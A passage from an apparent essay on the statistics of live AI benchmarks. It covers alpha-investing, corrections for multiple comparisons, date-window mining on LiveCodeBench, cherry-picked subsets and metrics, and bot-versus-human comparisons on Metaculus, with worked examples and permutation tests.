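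Another difficulty is that problems from the same contest are not independent draws. The method accepts any score between 0 and 1, so an evaluator could instead place one bet per contest on each model's average score in it. This leaves far fewer bets, and the contests must still come from an unchanging source.

Once all of a quarter's items are available, the evaluator can shuffle them, score the models in that order and stop early if the ranking becomes clear. This saves computation and gives a valid statement about that quarter's items, but not about later ones. The rules also forbid choosing items in response to the scores, and LiveBench's practice of releasing harder tasks as models improve comes close to this. The evaluator may stop at any time but may not choose the start date afterwards.

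New models are a bigger obstacle, because the list of orderings must be complete before the first bet. A new model adds orderings that nobody was tracking, and it has no uncontaminated scores on items from before its training cutoff. Khosravi and Huo mention that the error allowance could be divided in advance among future entrants. For example, the first group of models could get 0.025, the second 0.0125 and so on, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 0.05.

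Under that scheme the tenth group's level is 0.00005, and a single claim requires about 20,000 units of wealth instead of 20. The gambler who stakes half and wins 70% of disputed problems would need about 520 problems instead of 160. LiveCodeBench added 1,055 problems in two years, so the claim would take about a year, up from under four months, and the model would probably have a successor by then.

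### A budget that successful tests refill

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, avoids this steady tightening by rewarding success. The evaluator holds a budget of allowable error and stakes part of it on each new test. A significant result adds to the budget, so the number of tests need not be known in advance. Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, a programming language for statistical analyses, uses a simple version of the rule:

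new budget = ½ × old budget + 0.025 if p ≤ ½ × old budget

new budget = ½ × old budget otherwise

The budget starts at 0.025, and each test uses half of the current budget as both its stake and its significance level. If every test succeeds, the budget approaches 0.05 and the significance level approaches 0.025. If the first five tests fail, the significance level falls from 0.0125 to 0.0004.

The order of the tests therefore matters. In Abuah's example from SWE-bench Verified, comparing the 1st and 20th entries gives a p-value of 0.002, and comparing the 2nd and 11th gives 0.014. If they are tested in that order, both pass, because the first passes at 0.0125 and this raises the level for the second to 0.01875. In the reverse order, the 0.014 result fails at 0.0125 and the 0.002 result still passes at the reduced level of 0.00625, so the evaluator establishes only one difference from the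 same data. The evaluator must fix the order without regard to the results, for instance by submission date.

The guarantee is weaker than control of the false discovery rate. With V false differences among R declared ones, the rule keeps

E[V] / (E[R] + 0.95)

at or below 0.05. The added 0.95 can hide a great deal when there are few declared differences. Abuah simulated equally good models, so that every declared difference was false, and this measure was still only 0.003.

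Alpha-investing also depends on a complete record of the tests. An evaluator who leaves out the failed tests gets back the stakes placed on them, and in Abuah's analysis of equal models, this omission pushed the measure above 0.05 after only five tests. Starting a new study with a fresh budget has a similar effect. The proof covers only a number of tests fixed in advance, so alpha-investing does not permit optional stopping. Each p-value must also be valid given the results of the earlier tests, which is doubtful when every comparison uses the same items.

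### 8,911 comparisons on one leaderboard

Abuah applied the budget and several standard corrections to the 134 public submissions on SWE-bench Verified, which form 8,911 pairs. The comparison used the 468 tasks that at least one submission had solved. For the first column of results, Abuah treated the tasks as independent, and for the second, treated each of the 12 code repositories they come from as a single unit.

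| Method | Differences declared, tasks independent | Differences declared, repositories as units |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7,835 | 6,987 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, valid under any dependence | 7,361 | 2,038 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 |
| Budget, in order of submission | 7,611 | 0 |
| Budget, from the top of the table down | 5,518 | 0 |

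Bonferroni, the strictest of the standard corrections, still left 6,467 differences significant when the tasks were treated as independent, because it assumes the p-values are valid.

The zeros in the second column also need careful interpretation. The repository test adds up each model's net wins within every repository and calculates how often randomly reversing the 12 results would produce a total at least as large. Twelve results can be reversed in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4,096, or 0.0005. Bonferroni's threshold for 8,911 comparisons is 0.000006, so no gap could meet it. When the budget is applied from the top of the table, it starts with the closest pairs. After five tests without a significant difference, its threshold is only 0.0004, which is also below the smallest possible p-value. In 500 random orders, it declared a median of 28 differences,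 with a range from 0 to 302.

Which column is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that one system is better at tasks from these 12 repositories, it is reasonable to treat tasks as the units, and most of the 6,467 differences are probably real. If the claim is about software repair in general, the sample is only the 12 repositories. Abuah simulated leaderboards of six equally skilled systems that happened to suit some repositories better than others. With tasks as the units, Bonferroni produced at least one false positive in 66% of the simulations, and the budget did so in 50%. With repositories as the units, both rates were below 2%.

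Live benchmarks built on contests have an advantage because new contests keep arriving. With 19 contests, the smallest possible p-value for the same kind of test is 0.000004, so a large, consistent gap can pass a Bonferroni correction for 8,911 comparisons.

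## Choosing the date window

Window mining means calculating a live benchmark score for several date ranges and publishing a favorable one. Once two models have answered every problem, comparing them over a new window only requires recalculating their averages, and LiveCodeBench's software does this from stored results for any start and end date. A developer can therefore mine windows in an afternoon using old problems, whereas optional stopping requires waiting for new ones.

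### How many windows a year contains

Twelve months contain 12 single months, 11 pairs of neighboring months, 10 runs of three, and so on up to the full year, for a total of 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 unbroken windows. Suppose models A and B are equally good, every month supplies the same number of problems, and an evaluator tests each window at the 0.05 level. The 12 single months share no problems, so their tests are independent, and the chance of a significant gap in at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing the other 66 windows can only raise this chance. Adding the six two-month windows that start in January, March, May and so on brings it to 52%.

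Half of these errors favor B, and A's developer would not announce those. The chance that A has a significant lead in at least one single-month window is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%.

| Windows the reporter can choose from | Number of windows | Chance of a significant gap in either direction | Chance of a significant gap favoring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full year only | 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Any start month, always ending in December | 12 | about 21% | about 10% |
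| Any single month | 12 | 46% | 26% |
| Any unbroken run of months | 78 | at least 52% | at least 26% |

The last column applies to a developer promoting its own model. The column before it applies to a journalist or leaderboard operator who would report a win for either model.

If two equally good models attempt 40 problems a month and disagree on a quarter of them, the paired standard error of the monthly gap is 7.9 points. Model A's lead in its best month out of twelve will then be about 1.63 × 7.9 = 13 points on average. A reporter who looks for the largest gap will usually choose a short window, because gaps vary most when there are few problems.

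The number of tests grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty equal models form 190 pairs, and 190 pairs over 78 windows make 14,820 tests. At the 0.05 level, the expected number of false positives is 741, because expected values add even when tests are dependent. But the tests share models and months, so false positives tend to occur together, and the number in a given year may be far below or above 741.

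Real benchmarks offer even more choice. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, analyzed LiveCodeBench's public results for 28 models over 24 months. Those months contain 300 windows, which makes 113,400 possible pairwise comparisons. Windows also don't have to start on the first of a month. A benchmark that draws on one contest a week has 1,378 unbroken windows in a year.

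### Choosing only the start date

A reporter who always includes the newest problems can choose only where the window starts. This is the problem of repeated looks with time reversed. Divide the items into k blocks of equal size, and let D₁ be A's net wins over B in the oldest block and Dₖ those in the newest. An evaluator who checks the results after every block looks at the sums

D₁, D₁ + D₂, D₁ + D₂ + D₃, …

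each divided by its standard error. A reporter who tries every start date looks at

Dₖ, Dₖ + Dₖ₋₁, Dₖ + Dₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₂, …

If the blocks are independent and the kind of item does not change, the blocks have the same joint distribution in either order. The largest standardized gap therefore has the same distribution in both lists, and the error rates for repeated looks still apply. With ten possible start dates, for example, the chance of at least one significant gap between equal models is 19.3%, the same as for ten looks. The chance of at least one that favors a named model is about half that.

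The two shortest windows contribute 8.3 percentage points of this 19.3% risk, because the longer windows have most of their problems in common.

Because of the symmetry, the betting method for repeated looks also works in reverse order. An evaluator can bet on the newest problem first and continue towards the oldest. If the models are equally good and the items are independent and unchanging, the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the guarantee covers every start date at once, but only for one end date. When the next batch arrives, the betting has to start again from the new last item, and an evaluator who makes claims after several batches would have to split the error allowance between them.

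Neither result holds exactly on a real benchmark. Blocks of unequal size change the percentages somewhat, because they change how much successive windows overlap. It is more serious if difficulty or topic drifts over time, because the old and new blocks are then not interchangeable. If an early start date includes problems from before a model's training cutoff, the gap may reflect contamination, which no correction for the number of windows removes.

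### What economists found

Economists face a similar choice when they test a forecasting method on historical data. They fit the method to the first part of a series and test it on the rest, so they have to choose where to split the series. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) calculated the effect of trying every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reporting the smallest p-value. They compared a forecasting model with a simpler one that lacked one of its parameters. When the extra parameter was useless, a nominal 5% test gave a false positive about 15% of the time, and the rate was higher for models with more extra parameters.

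Short test periods were the most prone to spurious results. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the sample, which leave at most a fifth of the data for testing, raised the error rate above 10%. When the larger model was in fact better, the smallest p-value tended to come from an early split, with a long test period. A lead that appears only in the last few weeks of a live benchmark therefore deserves more suspicion than one that also holds over the year.

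Live benchmarks share the structure of this problem: the end of the test period is fixed, the start is open, and the candidate periods overlap. But the 15% figure doesn't apply to them, because moving the split in Hansen and Timmermann's setting also changes how much data the forecasting model learns from, and the researcher refits the model after every new observation. A language model stays the same whichever problems count towards its score, so the simpler rates for repeated looks fit better. Hansen and Timmermann's test also looks only for an advantage of the larger model, so the 15% counts only errors in that model's favor and isn't comparable with the 19.3% for ten start dates, which counts errors in both directions.

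Hansen and Timmermann add that researchers may mine splits collectively, each trying only one split but choosing it with knowledge of which splits worked for others. The same can happen when a developer copies a date range from a rival's announcement. Copying makes the scores comparable, but if the rival picked the range because its own model scored well on it, similar models will tend to score well too.

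*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) studies a different kind of window, the estimation window, which is the stretch of past data used to fit a forecasting model. Published studies of exchange rates had used windows ranging from 42 quarterly observations to 216 monthly ones, and usually reported just one length. Trying many lengths and publishing only the best result produces false positives, while a single arbitrary length may be too long or too short to reveal a real effect.

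Evaluators don't refit a language model for each date range, so this choice has no direct counterpart on a live benchmark, but the remedy can still be applied there. Rossi and Inoue calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range, take the largest, and compare it with the values the largest would take by chance. They also offer a version that averages the statistic over all the lengths, for researchers with no prior reason to prefer one. They recommend a standard range, from 15% to 85% of the sample, so that researchers can't choose the range to get the result they want. When they applied the method to exchange rates, the evidence that economic models could forecast them became much stronger. Searching over windows is therefore acceptable if the test accounts for the search.

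### A test that allows for the search

A similar test for two language models can use the individual problems. It works as follows:

1. List the allowed windows, such as every unbroken run of months in the past year.
2. In each window, take the number of problems that only A solved minus the number that only B solved, and divide by the square root of the number of problems on which they disagree. This is the standardized gap. Record the largest one in any window, ignoring the sign if a win for either model would have been reported.
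3. Toss a coin for every problem, and on heads swap the two models' scores on it. The swap applies in every window that contains the problem.
4. Recalculate all the windows with the swapped scores, and record the largest standardized gap again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 another 9,998 times, for 9,999 in all. The p-value is one plus the number of repetitions that matched or exceeded the real result, divided by 10,000.

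If the models are equally good, in the sense that either could have produced either score on any problem, the real data are one of many equally likely arrangements. The real maximum will then be among the top 5% of maxima no more than 5% of the time. Overlap between windows needs no separate treatment, because the swapped data sets have the same overlap. If problems from one contest are related, the evaluator should toss one coin per contest.

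Suppose A and B disagree on ten problems every month. A wins nine of them in July and five in every other month. A's developer reports July, for which an ordinary exact test gives a p-value of 0.02. But when the two models' results are swapped at random, one model wins at least nine of the ten disputed problems in at least one month 23% of the time. The adjusted p-value is therefore at least 0.23, and including longer windows in the search can only increase it. If only wins for A count, the adjusted p-value is at least 0.12.

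Correcting for the choice of window makes real differences harder to detect. Under the normal approximation, the threshold for all 78 windows is between 2.86 and 3.41 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single window. If the year has 480 problems and the two models disagree on a quarter of them, the full-year lead needed for significance rises from 4.5 points to between 6.5 and 7.8. The threshold rises less when there are fewer windows to choose from. If the reporter could choose only among the latest three, six and twelve months, it would be at most 2.39 standard errors, or about 5.5 points over the full year.

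A significant result supports a claim about any window whose standardized gap exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. The test corrects only the p-value, so the selection effect still exaggerates the gap in that window.

An outsider can run the test without the developer's help if both models' results on each problem are public, but not if the developer publishes only a single percentage. LiveCodeBench publishes results for each problem on its leaderboard, and Thomas and colleagues used them. Window mining is easier to check than private testing of model variants, because anyone can list all the windows in a year and assume the developer tried every one, whereas only the developer knows how many variants it discarded.

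### Date ranges in published scores

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has published its evaluation software, *GLM-SIMPLE-EVALS*. Its LiveCodeBench option accepts either "2407_2501", which presumably stands for July 2024 to January 2025, or "v6", the sixth release of the benchmark. The label "v6" could mean the full sixth release, which goes back to May 2023, or only the problems that were new in that release.

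The ambiguity caused trouble when Z.ai reported a LiveCodeBench score of 82.8 for its model GLM-4.6. In *What is the Time Range Selected in the LCB V6 Benchmark?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user wjmcat had tried five date ranges without reproducing the score and asked which dates it covered. The table gives the results, with problem counts worked out from the decimals in the post.

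| Dates tried | Problems | Score | Standard error | Share of problems labeled hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to January 2025 | 329 | 76.0% | 2.4 points | 44% |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 454 | 76.7% | 2.0 points | 45% |
| January 2025 | 57 | 75.4% | 5.7 points | 42% |
| January to April 2025 | 182 | 77.5% | 3.1 points | 45% |
| February to April 2025 | 131 | 79.4% | 3.5 points | 47% |

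The highest score was 3.4 points below the reported score, and the lowest was 7.4 points below. Chance could explain the differences among the five results. The first and last rows, which share only the problems dated 1 February, differ by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.2.

Z.ai replied that it had used the v6 version of the data set and linked to a file, but did not give a start or end date. It also listed its sampling settings, recommended a way of running the model, and said that interruptions to its online service could lower scores slightly. It later published an evaluation guide for the model. The missing 3 to 7 points could come from the dates, the settings or the service, and wjmcat's results do not show how much each contributed.

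On problems from the nine months starting in August 2024, GLM-4.6 solved 92% of the easy and medium ones and 58% of the hard ones. About 45% of the problems were hard, compared with 25% from September 2023 to May 2024, according to counts by Jain and colleagues. With the same success rates and only 25% hard problems, GLM-4.6 would have scored about 83% instead of 77%. A change of dates can therefore raise a score by about 6 points without contamination, luck or any improvement in the model, though this does not establish that Z.ai used older problems.

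A change in difficulty distorts a comparison less when both models face the same problems. The risk is greatest when a developer compares its own model's score on one date range with a rival's published score on another. GLM-4.6's scores on the two mixes of problems differ by 6 points, even though the model is the same.

Date ranges can differ without anyone having chosen them to flatter a model. A model with a later training cutoff needs a later start date, and a new release of the benchmark moves the end date. A developer may keep an old range to compare a new score with earlier ones, or extend a range that contains too few problems. The range may also result from software defaults. *live code bench*, a documentation page for the evaluation tool EvalScope, lists the start and end dates as optional, so a user who leaves them out may report a score on the whole set without having thought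 about a date window.

A benchmark's version number also implies a date range that few readers will know. According to NVIDIA, the first LiveCodeBench release runs from May 2023 to March 2024, so scores on "release 1" and "release 6" cover different periods even though both use a complete release.

One range can serve several models if it begins after the latest of their training cutoffs. Kadam (2026) used such a range in *Beyond Passing Tests* to test techniques for improving the quality of generated code. Many of the techniques had lowered the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, an older and probably contaminated test. On contests held after all the tested models' cutoffs, no technique changed correctness by more than the 95% interval. The two tests differ in more than their dates, so contamination is not the only possible explanation for the different results. Using the same range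 for every model does at least remove any suspicion that dates were chosen to suit each one.

### When models really do change places

A developer accused of window mining can answer that the ranking really has changed and that a recent window is more relevant. This is sometimes true, because new problems may call for skills that favor one of two models even if both models are unchanged.

A change at the top of a ranking is poor evidence of this on its own. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a live benchmark of twelve models that forecast series such as air quality, river flow and market prices. The lead passed among four models in four consecutive weekly rankings. They interpret this as performance changing as new data arrive, but report no test or interval for the changes. If four models were equally good and the weeks were independent, the leader would change at least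 once in 98% of four-week periods.

The choice of period clearly affects which model leads on this benchmark, whatever the reason. Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank in the main results on the same error measure, but it was not among the four weekly leaders. Wen and colleagues also score each model's stability by the standard deviation of its error across periods. This standard deviation reflects both real change and sampling noise, so a steady model can look unstable if each period contains little data.

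Thomas and colleagues have stronger evidence of real change. They evaluated 19 open models on twelve collections of dated material. For one collection, about two million research papers from 2007 to 2022, the models had to classify each paper by subject from its title. A Qwen3 model was the best in 10 of the 11 years used for testing predictions. Predicting the best model from the average over all earlier years gave a Llama model every time, because that average still included the years when Llama had been ahead. With well over 100,000 papers in an average year, sampling noise is a small fraction of a point, so it cannot explain a reversal that lasts a decade.

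Thomas and colleagues used each month's LiveCodeBench score to predict a later one. The average error was 8.2 points for the following month and 18.7 points for a month one year later. Noise could account for most of the first error, but it cannot account for the second. Two months with 44 problems each would differ by about 5 to 8.5 points on average even if nothing had changed, depending on how much repeated attempts reduce the noise. Recent scores still predicted better when the researchers used only months after each model's training cutoff, so contamination does not fully explain the difference either.

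Better predictions of scores do not always mean better predictions of the winner. Some of the error is shared by all the models, as when a month's problems are unusually hard, and does not affect their ranking. Thomas and colleagues separated out this shared error on their collections of dated material. Predicting from the latest month instead of the average of all earlier months reduced the average error by 19.8% before they removed the shared error, but by only 3.3% afterward. The latest month was also worse than the average of earlier months at picking the best model.

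Using the latest year of data reduced the average error by 35.1%, or 25.5% without the common part, and identified the best model more often than using the long-run average did. A statistical forecast based on the whole monthly history also improved the choice of model. These results support giving recent data more weight, but not ranking models on a single month.

A lead can be significant in one window and not in another without having changed significantly, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it changed has to test the change itself. In the earlier example, A won nine of the ten disputed problems in July and five of ten in every other month. The July result is significant on its own (p = 0.02) and the August result is not, but an exact test of whether A's share differed between the two months gives p = 0.14. With 40 problems a month, even a model with a steady 5-point lead will fall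 behind in about three months out of twelve.

For larger samples, let g₁ and g₂ be A's paired lead in two windows that share no problems, with standard errors s₁ and s₂. The test statistic is

z = (g₁ − g₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant, provided that the evaluator chose the windows beforehand. With 40 problems in each window and disagreement on a quarter of them, A's lead has to shift by about 22 points. With 349 problems in each, a shift of 7.4 points is enough.

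Testing all the months together avoids choosing two of them. The evaluator calculates

Q = Σ (gₘ − ḡ)² / sₘ²

where gₘ is A's lead in month m, sₘ is its standard error and ḡ is the average lead, with more precise months given more weight. If A's true lead is constant, Q over twelve months averages 11 and exceeds 19.7 only 5% of the time. With monthly standard errors of 7.9 points, the leads need a standard deviation of about 10.6 points across months before the test detects a change. It treats the months as unordered, so it can miss a slow drift that a trend line through the monthly leads would reveal.

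An evaluator who wants to say when the ranking changed has to search for the date, and must correct for that search separately. The procedure is like the one for mined windows, except that the evaluator shuffles the dates of the problems, or of whole contests, instead of swapping the models' scores. Each pair of scores stays together, so shuffling preserves A's overall lead but removes any pattern over time. If the largest before-and-after difference in the real data is greater than the largest difference in 95% of the shuffles, the lead probably changed.

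Showing that a change is real does not show what caused it. Zhang and Stadie found that, among forecasting questions dated after each model's cutoff, models did better on the older ones. This advantage collapsed for all five models together when they were compared over the same period, so it reflected the dates more than the individual models. An evaluator who finds that B has overtaken A should therefore check that both were scored on the same problems, and that B's later training cutoff has not simply given it fresher knowledge. If the change survives those checks, the evaluator can test it on the next batch of problems, which played no part in finding it.

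## Choosing subsets and metrics

A reporter who accepts a fixed date window can still choose which of its problems to count and how to score them. LiveCodeBench labels every problem with one of three platforms and one of three difficulty levels. A reporter can keep any combination of platforms and any combination of difficulty levels, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 subsets, although some contain few problems. Each model writes ten programs per problem, so the reporter can also choose between the share of programs that pass and the share of problems with at least one passing program. That makes 98 possible scores for one window, and 7,644 for the 78 windows in a year.

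Easy, medium and hard problems don't overlap, so if models A and B are equally good, the chance of a significant gap at the 5% level on at least one difficulty level is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With nine groups, one for each combination of platform and difficulty level, the chance is 37%.

### One analysis out of many

A developer who calculates all nine gaps and publishes the best one is cherry-picking deliberately. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a more innocent problem, in which an analyst looks at the data, chooses one sensible analysis and runs only that, but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.

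Suppose a developer believes that its new model A reasons better than model B. The results show A ahead on hard problems and tied with B on easy ones. The developer tests the gap on hard problems, because they need the most reasoning, and gets p = 0.03. If A had been ahead on easy problems instead, the developer would have tested those and explained that better reasoning prevents careless mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, and the developer has calculated only one p-value.

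The false positive rate still rises, because it depends on what the analyst would do with every data set that chance could have produced. Suppose the hard and easy problems are two equal halves of the window, and the analyst always tests the half with the larger standardized gap. That test is significant whenever either half has a significant gap. If the two models are equally good, this procedure gives a false positive 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, the same rate as testing both halves.

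More generally, if the analyst will run one of J possible tests,

P(false positive) = Σ P(the analyst chooses test j, and test j is significant)

where the sum runs over all J tests. If the choice has nothing to do with the results, each term is the probability of choosing test j times 0.05, and the terms add up to 0.05. If the choice depends on the results, each term can be as large as 0.05, so the total can reach 0.05 × J.

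Flexibility is therefore harmful only when the evaluator's choices depend on the scores. If an evaluator removes problems with faulty hidden tests before seeing which model solved them, the false-positive rate stays at 5%, but it rises if the evaluator looks for faults only in the problems that A failed, even if every fault is real.

Gelman and Loken give a similar example from psychology. A study linked men's arm circumference, combined with their social status, to their views on redistributing wealth. The link was not significant in the American sample until the researchers dropped two survey questions they considered unreliable there. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but point out that the researchers made them in light of the data.

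Having a hypothesis in advance doesn't rule out multiple comparisons if many different results would support it. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen, and told critics that this hypothesis came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken don't dispute that, but reply that a significantly worse result for erotic pictures would also have fitted the theory, since arousal might interfere with the students' foresight. The hypothesis that model A reasons better than model B is just as loose, because a lead on any of several benchmark subsets would support it.

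Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize people for analyses they never ran, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur. They conclude that anyone who uses a p-value has to consider what the analyst would have done with such data.

An analyst who deliberately searched can list the tests and correct for them, but someone who ran a single test often can't say how many others were possible. The score-swapping test from the previous section can help if the analyst lists every subset and metric that readers would have accepted, then compares the largest observed gap across that list with the largest gaps after random swaps. If the list is incomplete, the test may not fully correct for the choice of subset and metric.

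The problem matters most when gaps are small and noisy. A lead of five standard errors has a p-value of about 0.0000006, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 7,644 scores, but a lead of 2.2 standard errors would not remain significant after a correction for two.

### Picking the test data

Developers of forecasting methods usually test them on a handful of data sets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of data sets can change a ranking. They ran 13 methods on 13 data sets of economic, retail, traffic and other series, then looked for the subsets of a given size on which each method ranked highest.

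Most studies use about four data sets, and there are 715 ways to choose four out of 13. By picking the four that best suit each method, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as one of the top three. With three data sets, those shares were 54% and 92%. Using six data sets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but a researcher could still place 77% of the methods in the top three.

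These percentages show what a selective reporter could do, not how often anyone has done it. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for a random choice of a few unrepresentative data sets, so their term covers unlucky choices as well as deliberate ones.

Selective reporting could help some methods more than others. Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set, could be presented as the best on up to five data sets. The rankings of ETS, an older statistical method, were much steadier. On a live benchmark, a model with very uneven results across categories likewise benefits most from a favorable subset. Its lead on that subset may be real, but it is wrong to present it as a lead on the whole benchmark.

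An older example shows how convincing a chosen subset can look. The UCR archive is a collection of data sets for testing methods that classify time series, such as heartbeats or the outlines of leaves. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), the archive's maintainers wrote a mock research report on a method called FQT, which had a lower error rate than a standard method on all 20 data sets in its results table, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

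Every number in the mock report was true. FQT simply discards the first quarter of every series and then applies the standard method. Of the 85 data sets then in the archive, it reduced the error rate by at least one point on 19 but not on the other 66. On one data set of medical images, its error rate was 23 points higher.

If FQT and the standard method were equally likely to win on each data set, 20 wins out of 20 would have a p-value of about 0.000002. Even after a Bonferroni correction for a thousand competing methods, a reader would still have concluded that FQT was better. Such corrections assume that the reader knows how the author chose the data sets, but here the author chose them based on their results.

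Dau and colleagues stress that an outsider usually can't tell a fair subset from a biased one. They quote three papers that used 11, 22 and 48 of the archive's data sets without explaining the choice, but they don't accuse any of them of cheating. They also praise a paper that used 17 data sets and explained that its algorithm was slow and these data sets were small. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers had to promise informally to test on every data set before they could download the archive, but some still reported results on only a few.

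### When two rankings answer different questions

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared methods for forecasting sales at their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace for on-site technical repairs. The company's own method takes sales from the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting total sales, and no other method was significantly better. But it ranked 23rd of 25 at forecasting sales to each of 1,887 customers over the same period, and 19 methods were significantly better.

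The two rankings also differed in the methods included, the forecast dates and the measure of error. When Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and the same dates for both, the company's method still ranked second on the total and 17th on individual customers. Giving large customers more weight didn't explain the reversal either.

This happens because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out when added together. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's sales move by 32%. Almost any method can follow the smooth total, but last year's figure predicts an erratic customer's sales poorly. The company's method fell from second place to 14th when Islam and Mohammed split the total into just five groups of customers.

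The two rankings concern different tasks, and a method can be good at one and bad at the other, so the reversal is not a false positive. Chance can't explain the method's poor result on individual customers, because it came 23rd in 1,992 of the 2,000 times Islam and Mohammed redrew the customers. Its second place on the total is less certain, because that comparison used only 126 monthly errors, against 66,068 for the customers.

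More data can help show whether two rankings differ by luck or because they measure different things. A lucky lead tends to disappear as items accumulate, whereas rankings that measure different things will both become more precise and still differ.

The same reversal can happen on a language benchmark that averages over categories. Suppose a test has 300 coding questions and 50 questions on following instructions:

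| | Coding | Instructions | Average over questions | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 50% | 60.3% | 56.0% |
| Model B | 58% | 60% | 58.3% | 59.0% |

Model A leads by 2 points if every question counts equally, and model B leads by 3 if the two categories count equally. Which model is better depends on how much the reader cares about following instructions, so having ten times as many questions would not settle it.

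When a model attempts each problem several times, there is also a choice of how to score the attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. If the score is the share of programs that pass, the first model scores 50% and the second 40%. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of ten programs passes, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores over 99%. The second model is better for a user who can check ten programs automatically, but the first is better for a user who will run the first program a model writes.

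Multiplicity corrections can't resolve such cases, because they account for chance and chance isn't the cause. Islam and Mohammed recommend that evaluators state the unit of analysis, such as the total or the customer, before they name a winner. If a developer picks the unit only after seeing which one favors its model, the model's lead may be partly luck and may also matter to few users.

### Two forecasting results from one summer

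People and AI systems assign probabilities to future events on the forecasting platform Metaculus. It works as a live benchmark because new questions keep arriving and nobody knows the answers in advance. Two of its results from summer 2026 seem to disagree.

*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that on 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters and found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935).

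The two contests measured different things. The Cup ranks individual entrants, and anyone can enter, so the people in it are not necessarily the best human forecasters. It gives the most points to those who are closest to the truth for longest, which rewards early forecasts and frequent updates. Wilson's analysis of the previous season, *FutureEval Spring Results*, describes the design of the professional comparison. Each team's forecast combines those of its members, and only the forecast in place when a question closes counts. If the event happens, the bots' score is

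100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

so a score of 6 means that the bots gave the event about 53% when the professionals gave it 50%.

The Cup result shows that AI systems can finish ahead of a large field, but it is weaker evidence that they are better forecasters in general. A season has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns of "a heavy dose of luck". In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and an AI system the third. If all the serious contenders were equally good and half of them were AI systems, AI systems would take both top places about a quarter of the time. The winning bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems in September, which is better evidence of its own skill if the two contests shared few questions.

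The professional comparison is a better test of whether the best bots match skilled people. In the spring edition, Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from the bots' questions and chose the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get selected.

The teams could differ by several points, even though people often call a result like this a statistical tie. The summer gap and its p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from the bots being about 6.6 points behind to about 6.1 points ahead.

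The same series gives much stronger evidence that the bots have improved. They were 20.0 points behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026. The change is about four times its standard error, which is far too large to be sampling noise, but the questions and the team members also changed.

A reporter could draw quite different headlines from the professional comparisons alone:

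| Season | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Ten best bots against ten professionals, as teams | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points |
| Summer | All 274 bots as one team | Professionals ahead by 12.08 points |
| Summer | Individuals | Professionals take the top four places |
| Spring | Ten best bots against ten professionals, as teams | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points |
| Spring | The same teams, numeric questions only | Bots ahead by 3.47 points |
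| Spring | The same teams, yes-or-no questions only | Professionals ahead by 2.51 points |
| Spring | The same teams, share of questions won | Professionals win 64% |

The choice of test can also change whether a result is significant. In spring, the professionals' average lead was not significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247. But they won about 63 of the 99 questions, and a test that only counts wins would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.009. The two tests disagree because the bots won less often but by larger margins. Average score is the better measure for someone who would lose heavily from a confident mistake, and the share of wins is better for someone who only wants to know which team will usually be closer. An analyst who switched to counting wins because the average was not significant would be choosing the test based on the data, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe.

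How well an AI system appears to do also depends on what it is compared with. On ForecastBench, another live forecasting benchmark, an AI system called Cassi was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the prediction-market prices they had been shown. Of these, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system can therefore match the best people on those questions without adding anything to the market price.

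### Scores that developers leave out

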